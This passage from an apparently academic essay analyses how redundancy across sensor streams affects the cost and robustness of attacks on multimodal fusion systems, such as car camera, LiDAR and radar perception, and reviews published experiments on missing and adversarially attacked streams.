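| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

A fourth sensor that the object cannot fool would not help at m = 2. The object would still fool the other three, leaving one report when the car requires two.

Khan and colleagues list a common-cause attack of this kind, in which objects wrapped in metal foil can deceive camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously. Shared wiring can have a similar effect. According to Xiao and colleagues, redundant sensors don't protect against interference that an attacker injects through a cable, because the signal can reach all of them.

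### Do the prices add up?

The model assumes that the cost of controlling two sensors is the sum of the costs of controlling each one. Security engineers make a similar assumption in some attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. If the attacker needs every step, the engineers add the costs, and if any one step is enough, they assume the attacker chooses the cheapest.

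Adding up the lowest cost of getting past each obstacle can overstate the minimum cost of an attack. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must get past a turnstile and then a door to enter an office. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Adding the lowest cost for each obstacle gives $30 + $80 = $110, but the minimum is $100 because the intruder can use the same badge twice.

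Like the forged badge, one object fools all three sensors, so the attack costs 2. If the attacker had to fool each sensor separately, it would cost 1 to attack the camera directly and 2 for each of the other two sensors, for a total of 5.

Attackers can also spread the cost of developing an attack over many victims. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) studies thieves who use a single vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same system. If 4 of the 5 units it costs to attack the LiDAR go into developing the attack and 1 into carrying it out, a hundred attacks cost 104 units, or 1.04 each.

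Other effects make a joint attack take more effort than the separate attacks combined. Xiao and colleagues note that even sensors of the same kind can be hard to attack together, because different motion sensors usually resonate at different sound frequencies. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that many attacks must also last for several consecutive frames, since tracking software tolerates brief errors. If an attack on one sensor has a 90% chance of working in each frame, independent of the other frames, it lasts for ten frames in a row 35% of the time. Two independent attacks of this kind both last that long only 12% of the time, so the attacker needs about eight tries on average instead of three.

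Failed attempts may also cost an attacker more than successful ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, criticise researchers for measuring an attack's cost by its total number of queries to a classifier. Queries that the system flags as bad cost more because they trigger further security filters.

Giving each sensor a single price is also a simplification, because blinding a sensor may cost less than making it show something false. Xiao and colleagues report that lasers costing less than $100 can blind optical sensors, in some cases from more than ten metres away, while some equipment for disturbing sensors with electromagnetic interference costs over $10,000. They leave out LiDAR spoofing, so their figures can't replace the model's prices. If blinding any of the three sensors cost 1, and the car treated a blinded sensor as seeing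 nothing, the costs of hiding at m = 1, 2 and 3 would be 3, 2 and 1 instead of 10, 5 and 1. A car that recognised the blinding could treat the sensor as a lost stream and ignore it.

### A higher price is not a guarantee

Worst-case robustness against a stated set of attacks means that the system gives the right answer under every attack in the set, including those that nobody has thought of yet. If x is the true set of readings, y the right answer and f the decision rule, then

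f(a(x)) = y for every attack a in the set.

One such set contains every possible change to any one stream. The majority vote of three exact sensors is robust against this set. Hiding an obstacle from the rule with m = 1 costs 10, but that rule is not robust against the set because an attacker can forge an obstacle by changing just one stream.

In the same notation, the attacker cost is

C = the lowest price of any attack a for which f(a(x)) ≠ y.

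By definition, the system withstands every attack that costs less than C, but researchers seldom know C. Each successful attack they find gives only an upper bound on C, while a guarantee requires a proven lower bound. If an extra sensor raises the lowest known attack cost from 1 to 5, an undiscovered attack may still cost 2.

Even a correct estimate of the resources an attack requires doesn't make the system robust against an attacker who has them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if an attack on one image classifier takes one second of computing time and an attack on another takes ten, the second is no more robust.

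The same work broke seven of the nine defences it examined from one conference. One of the seven resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". An attack that optimised over the random choices then reduced its accuracy to zero.

Attacks on sensors can also get cheaper. Xiao and colleagues observe that many published attacks use laboratory signal generators and amplifiers that are more capable than the attacks require. A smartphone could produce the sound for some of them, and a phone-sized software radio could produce some of the radio signals. If the price of controlling the radar fell from 4 to 1, the cost of defeating the majority vote would fall from 5 to 2, with no change to the car.

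Little is known about how much harder fusion makes attacks in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it seriously hinders attacks on single sensors, since the camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. But they add that fusion is not a certified method. Their review includes 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only 4 of them against a system with fusion.

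### What attackers can afford

Many security practitioners would reply that worst-case robustness is the wrong standard. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker with enough resources can defeat any system, and that real attackers act only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and found that 27% never mentioned cost. They accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it reasonable for companies to address more common threats first.

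Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are too unlikely to justify the expense of a robust model, though they also identify cases that require one. In their 2023 preprint, they suggest that nobody had observed such attacks in the wild because attacks that rely on full knowledge of the model are difficult in practice.

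*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) puts this reasoning into a formula. The value of an attack is the attacker's gain minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if that value is high enough. Raising the cost from 1 to 5 therefore deters someone who would gain 3, but not someone who would gain 20. The attacker can also subtract the expected loss from being caught. With a gain of 6, a cost of 5 and a 20% chance of a penalty of 10, the attack is worth 6 − 5 − 2 = −1.

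Extra sensors can increase an attacker's risk of being caught by requiring more equipment near the road for longer. For example, keeping a laser on a distant sensor often takes a fixed mount such as a tripod, which is harder to conceal than a hand-held device. This deterrence is useful against attackers with small budgets or much to lose.

But the case studies in Apruzzese and colleagues concern spam, phishing and a contest in evading detectors. Spammers and phishers attack repeatedly for money and can move on to an easier target. Someone who wants to crash a particular car may be willing to spend far more. The finding that real attackers prefer simple methods is also not reassuring if the simplest method is an object that fools every sensor.

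### When a price becomes a guarantee

An extra sensor that raises the cost of an attack also guarantees protection if something actually limits attackers to few enough streams for the overlap to correct. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) expresses this guarantee using a system's security index, the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must compromise to stay undetected. The system can detect any attack on fewer sensors than the index and correct any attack on fewer than half the index, just as the Hamming distance between messages determines how many errors can be detected and corrected. Three exact copies of a sensor have an index of 3, so the system can detect an attack on up to two of them and correct an attack on one, however much the attacker spends.

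Protecting a sensor from all attackers is one way to set such a limit. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) calculates an index for each component that an attacker could target, and treats protected sensors as unavailable to the attacker. A component's index is infinite if no undetectable attack on it is possible.

Counting sensors ignores differences in the cost of attacking them. For power grids, *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) starts with an index that counts the measurements an attacker must compromise, then defines another based on the resources the attack requires. In the car, attacking the camera and radar costs 5, while attacking the radar and LiDAR costs 9, even though each pair counts as two sensors.

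A limit on the attacker's budget can also guarantee robustness. An attacker with less than 5 to spend can control the camera or the radar but not both, and can't control the LiDAR, so the majority vote can correct the one compromised stream. As Kireev and colleagues point out, the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs rather than the exact prices, because a system that is robust at that bound is robust against anyone whose costs are at least as high.

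That lower bound has to account for steps that fool more than one sensor. If an object that costs 2 can fool all three sensors, the guarantee holds only for budgets below 2. The guarantee also covers only what all three sensors detect. Since only the camera detects the colour of a traffic light, faking that colour costs 1, however many LiDARs and radars the car has.

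## Measuring overlap and removing a stream

In the examples so far, we know exactly what each sensor detects, so the overlap between sensors is easy to calculate. With real recordings, engineers have to estimate the overlap from samples. They can then check the estimate by removing a stream and measuring how much worse the system performs.

### Estimating overlap from recordings

Liang and colleagues based their estimates on the definition from Bertschinger and colleagues, which takes unique information as a minimum over all joint distributions that preserve each stream's own relation to the answer Y. Synergy is the part of the total that depends on how the streams actually go together:

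S = I(Y;X1,X2) − min I_q(Y;X1,X2),

where q ranges over the same distributions. Redundancy follows by subtraction. In the exclusive-or example, neither bit alone is related to Y, so one of the permitted distributions makes all three variables independent. The minimum is therefore 0, the actual information is 1 bit, and S is 1 bit.

The distribution that leaves the most uncertainty about Y given both streams solves all of these minimisations at once. Liang and colleagues' first estimator, CVX, searches for it by writing each candidate distribution as a table with one cell for each combination of X1, X2 and Y. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer. But with 100 possible values for each variable, the table has a million cells, which is about the most the method can handle, so images or sounds first have to be sorted into a limited number of clusters.

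The second estimator, BATCH, does not use the table. A neural network assigns a weight to every combination of readings and answers within a small batch of examples. The program rescales these weights repeatedly until they agree with two classifiers, each trained on one stream alone. It then adjusts the network so that the weights move closer to the distribution specified in the definition. BATCH can handle raw, continuous features, but its estimates depend on how good those classifiers are.

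### How accurate the estimates are

Both estimators gave the exact answers for small logical functions such as exclusive-or. Liang and colleagues also built synthetic datasets with 50-dimensional hidden variables, some shared between the streams and some private to one. In one dataset the label depended only on the shared variables, so all the information, which they put at 0.58 bits, should have been redundant. CVX estimated 0.16 bits of redundancy and BATCH estimated 0.29.

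The 0.58 figure is inferred from the best model's accuracy, about 75%, so the shortfall may not be as large as it looks. The figure matches the earlier bound for two equally likely answers, 1 − log₂(1/0.75) = 0.585, which is a loose upper limit on the information. If no rule could beat 75%, the tighter bounds put the remaining uncertainty between 0.50 and 0.81 bits, so the streams carry between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. The four parts from CVX add up to 0.21 bits and those from BATCH to 0.33, both within that range.

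In another dataset, the label Y was a function of two private variables, one in each stream, and Liang and colleagues counted all of its information as synergy. CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and 0.07 of redundancy, and BATCH estimated 0.15 and 0.11. Here too the estimates may be more accurate than the authors' classification. Unrelated variables can have redundancy under the definition because each alone is some evidence about Y, as when Y is 1 only if two independent bits are both 1.

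The estimators correctly identified the largest part in all four datasets built around a single kind of information. They are more reliable for this than for measuring how many bits of overlap a system has.

### Some real datasets

The table gives estimates in bits for six real datasets. Each of the last two columns adds one stream's unique information to the synergy, which gives the information a system would lose if that stream were removed.

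| Dataset | R | U1 | U2 | S | Lost with stream 1 | Lost with stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST: digits, pictured and spoken | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| VQA 2.0: questions about pictures | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 5.79 | 4.92 |
| MOSEI: sentiment in videos | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MUStARD: sarcasm in videos | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
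| ENRICO: designs of app screens | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC: medical records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

In AV-MNIST, most of the information is unique to the picture, so a system could lose the sound and still perform almost as well. In VQA 2.0, three quarters of the information is synergy, because the dataset pairs the same question with different pictures that call for different answers. Losing either stream therefore removes most of the evidence. Sarcasm often comes from a clash between the words and how someone says them, which fits the high synergy in MUStARD.

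Nobody knows the true values for these datasets, so Liang and colleagues had three annotators score each kind of information from 0 to 5 in 50 examples from each of six datasets. They rescaled the scores to the same total as the estimates. In four datasets, the kind of information with the highest score also had the largest estimate. For sarcasm and humour, however, the annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the evidence lay in the language alone or in the combination.

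The most interesting disagreement is on AV-MNIST, where the annotators' scores translate to 0.57 bits of redundancy, almost half the total, while CVX estimated 0.10. A digit from 0 to 9 carries about 3.3 bits if all ten are equally likely, but CVX accounted for only 1.18 bits altogether. The clusters it uses have lost much of the information in the pictures and recordings, possibly including much of the overlap that the annotators noticed.

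### What the numbers leave out

The dispute over definitions affects R but not the last two columns of the table. A more practical problem is deciding what counts as a stream. Liang and colleagues generated points from two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin, with Y indicating which cloud each point came from. When the clouds lay along a diagonal and the streams gave the horizontal and vertical positions, the streams had both redundancy and synergy. When the streams instead gave the direction of a line through the origin and the signed distance along it, redundancy was zero, although the total information was the same.

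Re-encoding each stream separately cannot cause such a shift if the encoding loses no information, but the change to polar coordinates mixes the two streams. In a car, the hardware fixes the split between camera and LiDAR, but the estimates usually come from features that a network has extracted, and that extraction loses information.

*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence on the features. Its estimator, FastPID, uses the same definition as CVX and BATCH but starts with a quick approximation and refines it, so it is fast enough to run repeatedly during training. A controller trains each stream's encoder separately, pauses whichever one has more unique information, and starts joint training when synergy peaks. The recordings don't change during training, so changes in the estimates describe the encoders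 at each stage rather than the sensors. FastPID's speed doesn't remove that limitation or settle the dispute over definitions.

An estimate of overlap is also an average over the conditions in the dataset. Suppose a LiDAR always detects an obstacle, a camera detects it only by day, and 90% of the recordings are from the daytime. The redundancy is then 0.9 bits out of 1, and losing the LiDAR removes only 0.1 bits on average, but at night it removes the whole bit. If the dataset contains no night driving, the estimated redundancy is the full bit. Similarly, an estimate from a dataset without rain doesn't reflect that rain can impair both sensors at once.

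Bits also don't measure how easily someone could alter the evidence. A camera feature that is 0.01 for a red light and −0.01 for a green one carries one bit, just like a feature that is 1 for red and −1 for green. But to make a red light look green, an attacker would need to change the first feature by only a hundredth as much as the second.

### Which models lose most

Liang and colleagues next applied their estimator to trained models, using each model's predictions in place of the true answers, so the results describe how a model uses its streams. The amount of unique information a model used from a stream had a correlation of 0.8 with how much performance the model lost when that stream was missing.

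High unique information went with large losses, but some models with little unique information also lost a lot. Among cases with at most 0.05 bits of unique information, the loss correlated at 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. The theory predicts this pattern, since the loss depends on unique information and synergy together. The correlation of 0.01 concerns only the drop in performance, not the performance that remains, so it doesn't show that redundancy is useless.

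The agreement is also somewhat expected, because removing a stream is bound to change the predictions of a model that follows only that stream. Finding out how much of a loss is unavoidable requires comparing the model with one trained without the missing stream.

### Absent information and learned dependence

Sui and colleagues made that comparison for models that combine text with images. They tested nine model designs on three yes-or-no tasks, for 27 settings in all. Hateful Memes asks whether a meme is hateful, IU-XRay pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and SNLI-VE asks whether a sentence is true of a picture. For each setting they measured three F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right:

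- a model trained and tested with text and images
- the same model tested without images
- a matched model trained and tested on text alone

Removing the images lowered the multimodal models' scores by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. In all 27 settings, the multimodal model without images scored lower than the text-only model. With images, it beat the text-only model in 26 settings and tied in the other. Both models received the same text, so the multimodal models were failing to use evidence still available in the text.

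This makes it possible to split each loss in two. The gap between the full model and the text-only model reflects information that is absent without the images. The gap between the text-only model and the one that lost its images reflects a dependence on images that the model learned in training. Averaging the published scores over the nine designs gives these figures, in F1 points:

| Dataset | Absent information | Learned dependence | Total loss |
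|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| IU-XRay | 1.61 | 1.46 | 3.07 |
| SNLI-VE | 2.21 | 6.89 | 9.10 |
| All 27 settings | 1.43 | 3.31 | 4.74 |

About 70% of the average loss was therefore avoidable in principle. This figure is approximate because a trained text-only model is not the best possible text-only predictor, and the gaps depend on how well each model trained. Losses also varied widely between settings. Half lost at most 3.45 points, while five lost more than 11 and accounted for over half the total loss.

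Some of the small losses may mean little. On a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a rule that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 67 for the positive class. Many of the scores on Hateful Memes are close to that. If they are also F1 scores for the positive class, some of these models may have been little better than that rule even before a stream was removed.

The balance changes when the text is missing instead. Sui and colleagues tested this with one fusion model, whose text and image features adjust each other through cross-attention.

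| Dataset | Images removed: absent | Images removed: learned | Text removed: absent | Text removed: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.41 | 10.78 | 2.24 | 3.26 |
| IU-XRay | 3.60 | 0.97 | 9.25 | 1.74 |
| SNLI-VE | 4.79 | 15.50 | 17.90 | 4.26 |

On IU-XRay and SNLI-VE, removing the text hurt performance mostly because it removed information that no change to the model could restore. In SNLI-VE, the text includes the sentence that the model has to judge. The image-only model scored 68.74 on SNLI-VE in all three training runs, which suggests that it gave every image the same answer.

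Sui and colleagues also tested a multiple-choice task about pictures, where accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.9% without the images. Shuffling the images, so that each question came with another question's picture, lowered accuracy about as much, to 39.9%. Both scores were well below the 47.2% that a text-only model reached.

### Training for the gap

If training causes the dependence, changing the training should be able to remove it. Sui and colleagues retrained three models from scratch on SNLI-VE, combining an objective for examples with images and a second objective, given half the weight, for the same examples without images.

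| Model | No images, before | No images, after | Text-only model | Learned loss recovered | Change with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 66.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 88% | −0.9 |
| CLIP with averaged features | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 91% | −1.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 64% | −0.5 |

The retrained models recovered most of the avoidable loss, and performance with both streams fell by at most 1.4 points. Sui and colleagues' own method takes less computation. It finds the directions in feature space to which one layer of the finished model responds most strongly, and turns them towards those of the text-only model. This gained 8.1 points in the cross-attention model and lowered performance with images present by only 0.1, but it gained 1.4 points in CLIP and almost nothing in BLIP-2. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence in CLIP and BLIP-2 is spread over many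 layers.

Researchers have proposed many elaborate methods for handling missing streams. Some reconstruct the missing stream's features from the other streams, and some separate what the streams share from what is specific to each. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, compared three of these methods with a simple baseline, as part of a larger study of 19 fusion methods on nine datasets. The baseline encodes each stream separately and passes the results to a transformer, a network that can take inputs of varying length. The transformer ignores any missing streams. On a medical dataset that combines laboratory tests, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, the three elaborate methods did not reliably beat the baseline at any rate of missing data.

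The results on the other datasets are more mixed than that summary suggests. IMDer, which reconstructs missing features with a diffusion model, had a higher average than the better version of the baseline on six of the nine datasets. Three of those leads were about 0.1 points or less. The two largest, 3.0 and 4.6 points, were only slightly larger than the typical variation between test splits. In the efficiency comparison, IMDer took 203 seconds per pass through the training data, while the baseline took 15 seconds.

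The medical dataset is also a weak test of whether a method can use overlap. Diagnosis is commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. X-rays alone reached 0.645, laboratory tests 0.560 and electrocardiograms 0.496. The baseline with all three streams reached 0.643. Any method therefore has little evidence to work with when the X-ray is missing, and almost no lost information to recover when only the electrocardiogram is missing.

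Rheude and colleagues attribute many reported advances to loose testing. They found that some published results on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions, came from training and testing on the same speakers and choosing the final model by its test score. With separate speakers and a separate validation set, the accuracy of two such methods dropped from about 77% to 67% and 66%. Tests of robustness to missing streams can have the same flaws, so a gain of a few points over an untuned baseline is not strong evidence for a complicated method.

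### Exploiting overlap or suppressing it

Researchers disagree on whether a network should preserve overlap. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Redundancy-Adaptive Multimodal Learning for Imperfect Data* that exploiting overlap is the key to robustness. They worry about the lopsided split from Kim and Ghosh's linear model, in which a network reads a shared fact from only one of the streams that contain it.

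The method trains each stream's encoder to predict the answer on its own, which rewards the encoder for extracting shared facts as well as unique ones. Each encoder also outputs a variance for every feature, and the fusion step weights features by the inverse of that variance, so a stream's weight can differ from one feature to the next. If one stream gives a feature the value 2 with variance 1, and the other gives it 6 with variance 3, the weights are ¾ and ¼ and the fused value is 3.

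The results for Food-101, a dataset of dishes with pictures and text, show what is at stake. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | Image only | Text only | Both | Both, heavy image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 41.2 | 33.0 | 70.6 | 44.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 51.1 | 66.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 |

The text alone was enough for 66.5% accuracy, but ordinary fusion reached only half that. Under the heaviest image noise, the new method scored almost exactly the same as it did on text alone, as we would hope if it discounts a useless stream.

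Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate training. Averaged over the first three columns, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 65.4%, and the method still reached 63.5% when it weighted all streams equally. Adding examples with a missing stream to the ordinary model's training raised its text-only accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains Sui and colleagues got from a similar idea. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues used features extracted in advance by other networks, while the cross-attention model could also adjust its encoders.

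The noise in these experiments was random. A corrupted stream with wrong features but a low estimated variance would still receive a large weight.

In *Robust Multi-modal Task-oriented Communications with Redundancy-aware Representations*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the overlap between features from text, sound and video, which they send over a weak radio link so that a receiver can judge the speaker's sentiment. If the voice and the face both express pleasure, sending both uses extra capacity to convey the same fact. They therefore train the encoders to produce features that make it hard for discriminators, small networks trained to detect whether two features came from the same clip, to succeed. By the end of training, the discriminators did little better than guessing, so the features were close to independent, at least as far as those networks could detect.

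The system then fuses the features, compresses the result and transmits it. When noise on the link was four times as strong as the signal, the system had an F1 score of 79.4, compared with 66.0 for T-DeepSC, an earlier system. Its accuracy in distinguishing seven grades of sentiment was only one point higher than T-DeepSC's. The two systems differ in several ways, including how they compress each stream, so the gain can't be attributed to removing overlap alone.

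Independence has a price when a sensor fails. If two features Z1 and Z2 are independent of each other, then

I(Y;Z1) + I(Y;Z2) ≤ I(Y;Z1,Z2) ≤ H(Y),

because learning Z1 cannot make an independent Z2 less informative about the answer on average. For a one-bit answer, such as positive or negative sentiment, the two features can therefore supply at most one bit between them when each is used alone. At least one of them supplies half a bit or less. If that is the one that survives, Fano's inequality limits accuracy to 89%, even if the original recording would have settled the question. Two overlapping features could each supply the full bit.

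Fu and colleagues don't face this problem in their experiments, because all their sensors work and the noise affects the radio signal after fusion. The receiver never gets separate streams that could replace one another, so protecting the message depends on how robustly the transmitter encodes it. Removing duplicates leaves more capacity for that encoding. Chen and colleagues deal with faults before fusion, where the system needs a second copy of the evidence.

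A system that may suffer both faults can keep the overlap until fusion and remove it afterwards. If a camera and a LiDAR both detect an obstacle, each encoder can report it, and the transmitter can send the fused result once. The car can then still report the obstacle if either sensor fails. This works only if the sensors share a transmitter. If each sensor has its own radio link, both reports have to be sent, and the designer must decide whether protection against a lost link is worth the extra capacity.

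## Experiments that attack one stream

An attack on one stream can deprive a model of the evidence in that stream and also make it harder to identify which stream is unreliable. Karren Yang, Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues measured these two effects separately in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021). They compared ordinary and defended fusion models with an oracle model, which is given the identity of the attacked stream and uses only the others.

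### Three tasks, each with three streams

Every task had three streams, so two intact ones always remained:

- EPIC-Kitchens consists of 39,596 video clips filmed from the point of view of people working in kitchens. The model names the action, a combination of one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, from the pictures, the motion between frames and the sound.
- In KITTI, the driving dataset that Kim and Ghosh used, the model draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Its streams are a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras.
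- CMU-MOSI contains clips of people reviewing films. The model judges from the video, the voice and the words whether the opinion is positive or negative.

In these white-box attacks, the attacker knew everything about the model, including any defence, but could alter only one stream. The attacker could change each value in an image or depth map by at most 8 steps out of 256 (16 in KITTI), or replace one word per sentence in text. Within these bounds, the attacker searched for the perturbation that raised the model's loss the most.

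Yang, Lin and colleagues trained two ordinary fusion models on clean data. One concatenated the three streams' features before the final layers, and the other averaged the outputs of three single-stream models. For the oracle, they trained a separate two-stream model for each stream that might be attacked.

Their defence adds a detector that compares the features of all three streams. It outputs four probabilities, one for each stream being the odd one out and one for all three being consistent. The fusion layer contains four small networks, three that each leave out a different stream and one that uses them all. If the detector gives a 90% probability that the pictures are the odd one out, the network that leaves out the pictures supplies 90% of the fused features. The researchers trained the detector and the fusion layers on attacks against the defended model itself, but left the networks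 that extract features from each stream unchanged.

### Dividing the loss into three parts

On clean EPIC-Kitchens clips, ordinary fusion named 30.2% of actions correctly. An attack on the pictures cut that to 0.0%. The oracle, with only motion and sound, scored 21.9%, and the defended model scored 16.8%. The loss of 30.2 points therefore has three parts:

- 30.2 − 21.9 = 8.3 points for information, which the oracle also lacks because it can't use the pictures
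- 21.9 − 16.8 = 5.1 points for identification, since the defended model has to work out which stream to ignore
- 16.8 − 0.0 = 16.8 points for poor fusion, which the defended model avoids with the same feature extractors

When the colour image is attacked, the four scores for cars in KITTI are 93.5, 90.4, 85.1 and 14.3 (average precision at medium difficulty). Of the 79.2 points lost, information accounts for 3.1, identification for 5.3 and poor fusion for 70.8.

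The same subtraction works for every stream. The scores for MOSI are for the choice between positive and negative, where guessing gives 50%.

| Task and attacked stream | Clean | Oracle | Defended | Undefended | Information | Identification | Poor fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, pictures | 30.2 | 21.9 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 16.8 |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 22.1 |
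| Kitchen actions, sound | 30.2 | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 22.1 |
| KITTI cars, colour image | 93.5 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 70.8 |
| KITTI cars, LiDAR | 93.5 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 86.2 |
| KITTI cars, stereo depth | 93.5 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 86.2 |
| MOSI, voice | 79.8 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| MOSI, video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 51.2 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 18.7 |
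| MOSI, words | 79.8 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 39.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 26.6 |

Poor fusion accounts for at least 55% of the loss in every row. The two intact streams held enough evidence for a good answer, but in the ordinary models the attacked stream overrode them. Averaging did no better than joining the features. It scored 0.0% on kitchen actions whichever stream was attacked, and between 3.1 and 12.6 on cars.

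Earlier defences recovered less. Kim and Ghosh's method worked well against random noise, but after the researchers adapted it to these attacks, it scored 4.0 on cars when the colour image was attacked. It also lowered the clean score to 71.4. A method that learns how much weight to give each stream scored 57.2 under the same attack.

### Whether the detector did the work

The second part of the loss is only a rough measure of the effect of not knowing which stream is bad. On KITTI, the defended model scored 90.6 on cars in clean data, 2.9 points below ordinary fusion. The "identification" gap for an attack on stereo depth is 3.0 points, so nearly all of it may come from a drop in accuracy that the defence causes even without an attack. The 2.9-point difference may also be due to chance, because scores varied by one to three points between splits of the validation data.

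For kitchen actions, detection errors explain the gap well. When the pictures were attacked, the detector identified them 73.4% of the time. If the model matched the oracle in those cases and got everything else wrong, it would score 0.734 × 21.9 = 16.1%, close to the actual 16.8%. The same calculation gives 21.1% for attacks on motion and 21.7% for attacks on sound, and the model scored 22.1% in both cases.

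In the *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues also replaced the detector with one that guesses at random. Accuracy on kitchen actions under attack fell back to 0.0%, and the score on cars fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. On these two tasks, the extra layers and training helped little without a working detector.

On MOSI, by contrast, the model with the random detector was still right 63.0% of the time when the attacker changed the words, compared with 66.1% for the real detector and 39.5% for ordinary fusion. Only a small part of the improvement came from finding the bad stream. The rest probably came from training the fusion layers on altered inputs.

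### Overlap helps twice

Overlap reduces the first part of the loss because the remaining streams contain most of the information the attacker destroys. It can also reduce the second part, because a detector can find contradictions between streams only if they carry evidence about the same thing.

The results on the three tasks fit this account. The table shows how well models did with one stream and with three, and how often the detector was right. The detector has four possible outputs, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

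| Task | Weakest stream alone | Best stream alone | All three | Attacked stream found | Clean input recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 12.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 73.4–88.6% | 66.8% |
| MOSI | 59.3 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 86.4–95.3% | 94.8% |
| KITTI cars | 87.0 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.5–98.2% | 96.2% |

In KITTI, any single stream can find most cars, so the streams must overlap heavily. The detector correctly identified the attacked stream at least 93.5% of the time. In EPIC-Kitchens, the streams are more complementary, because images are better for recognising objects and motion is better for recognising verbs. The detector was less reliable there and raised a false alarm on a third of clean clips. These did little harm, since the defended model still named 31.4% of clean actions correctly.

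Three tasks are not enough to show that overlap caused the difference, because the tasks differ in many other ways. KITTI's three streams line up pixel by pixel, so the detector can compare them at each point in the scene, whereas sound and pictures line up only in time. The attacker was also allowed to change KITTI's images twice as much as the kitchen videos, and larger changes may be easier to detect. The feature extractors and the number of possible answers differ too.

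MOSI also fits less neatly than the table suggests. Yang, Lin and colleagues infer strong redundancy between voice and video because adding the voice to the video raises accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.8%. If overlap between the intact streams makes detection easier, an attack on the words should be the easiest to detect, since it leaves voice and video intact. It was the hardest, at 86.4%. One explanation is that the voice adds little because it is a weak stream, not because it overlaps heavily with the video. The voice alone is right only 59.3% of the time, so it contains little information that the video could duplicate. The attack on the words may also be harder to detect because it replaces a word rather than changing pixels.

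The detector may not rely mainly on shared evidence about the answer. When the researchers gave it only each stream's own predictions, its success on attacked kitchen clips fell to between 41.3% and 54.7%, so the full features contain other clues. Some may be details that two streams share but that don't affect the answer. Others may be traces that an attack leaves within a single stream, which a detector could notice without comparing streams. Testing the detector on clean but mismatched streams, such as the pictures from one clip and the sound from another, would help separate these possibilities.

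The streams are also not fully independent. KITTI's stereo depth comes from camera images, and the motion stream in EPIC-Kitchens comes from the video frames. The researchers altered one stream and left the other unchanged, but an attacker who changed what the camera sees would usually change both.

### Why the oracle is not a strict limit

A defended model can beat the oracle, which Yang, Lin and colleagues call an empirical upper bound. The oracle discards the attacked stream, although a bounded perturbation may leave useful evidence in it. The oracle is also a trained network, so it may fall short of the information ceiling for the two streams it uses.

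With the LiDAR under attack, the defended model scored 85.8 on KITTI cyclists and the oracle scored 85.3. This half-point difference means little by itself, because clean scores for cyclists varied by more than four points between splits.

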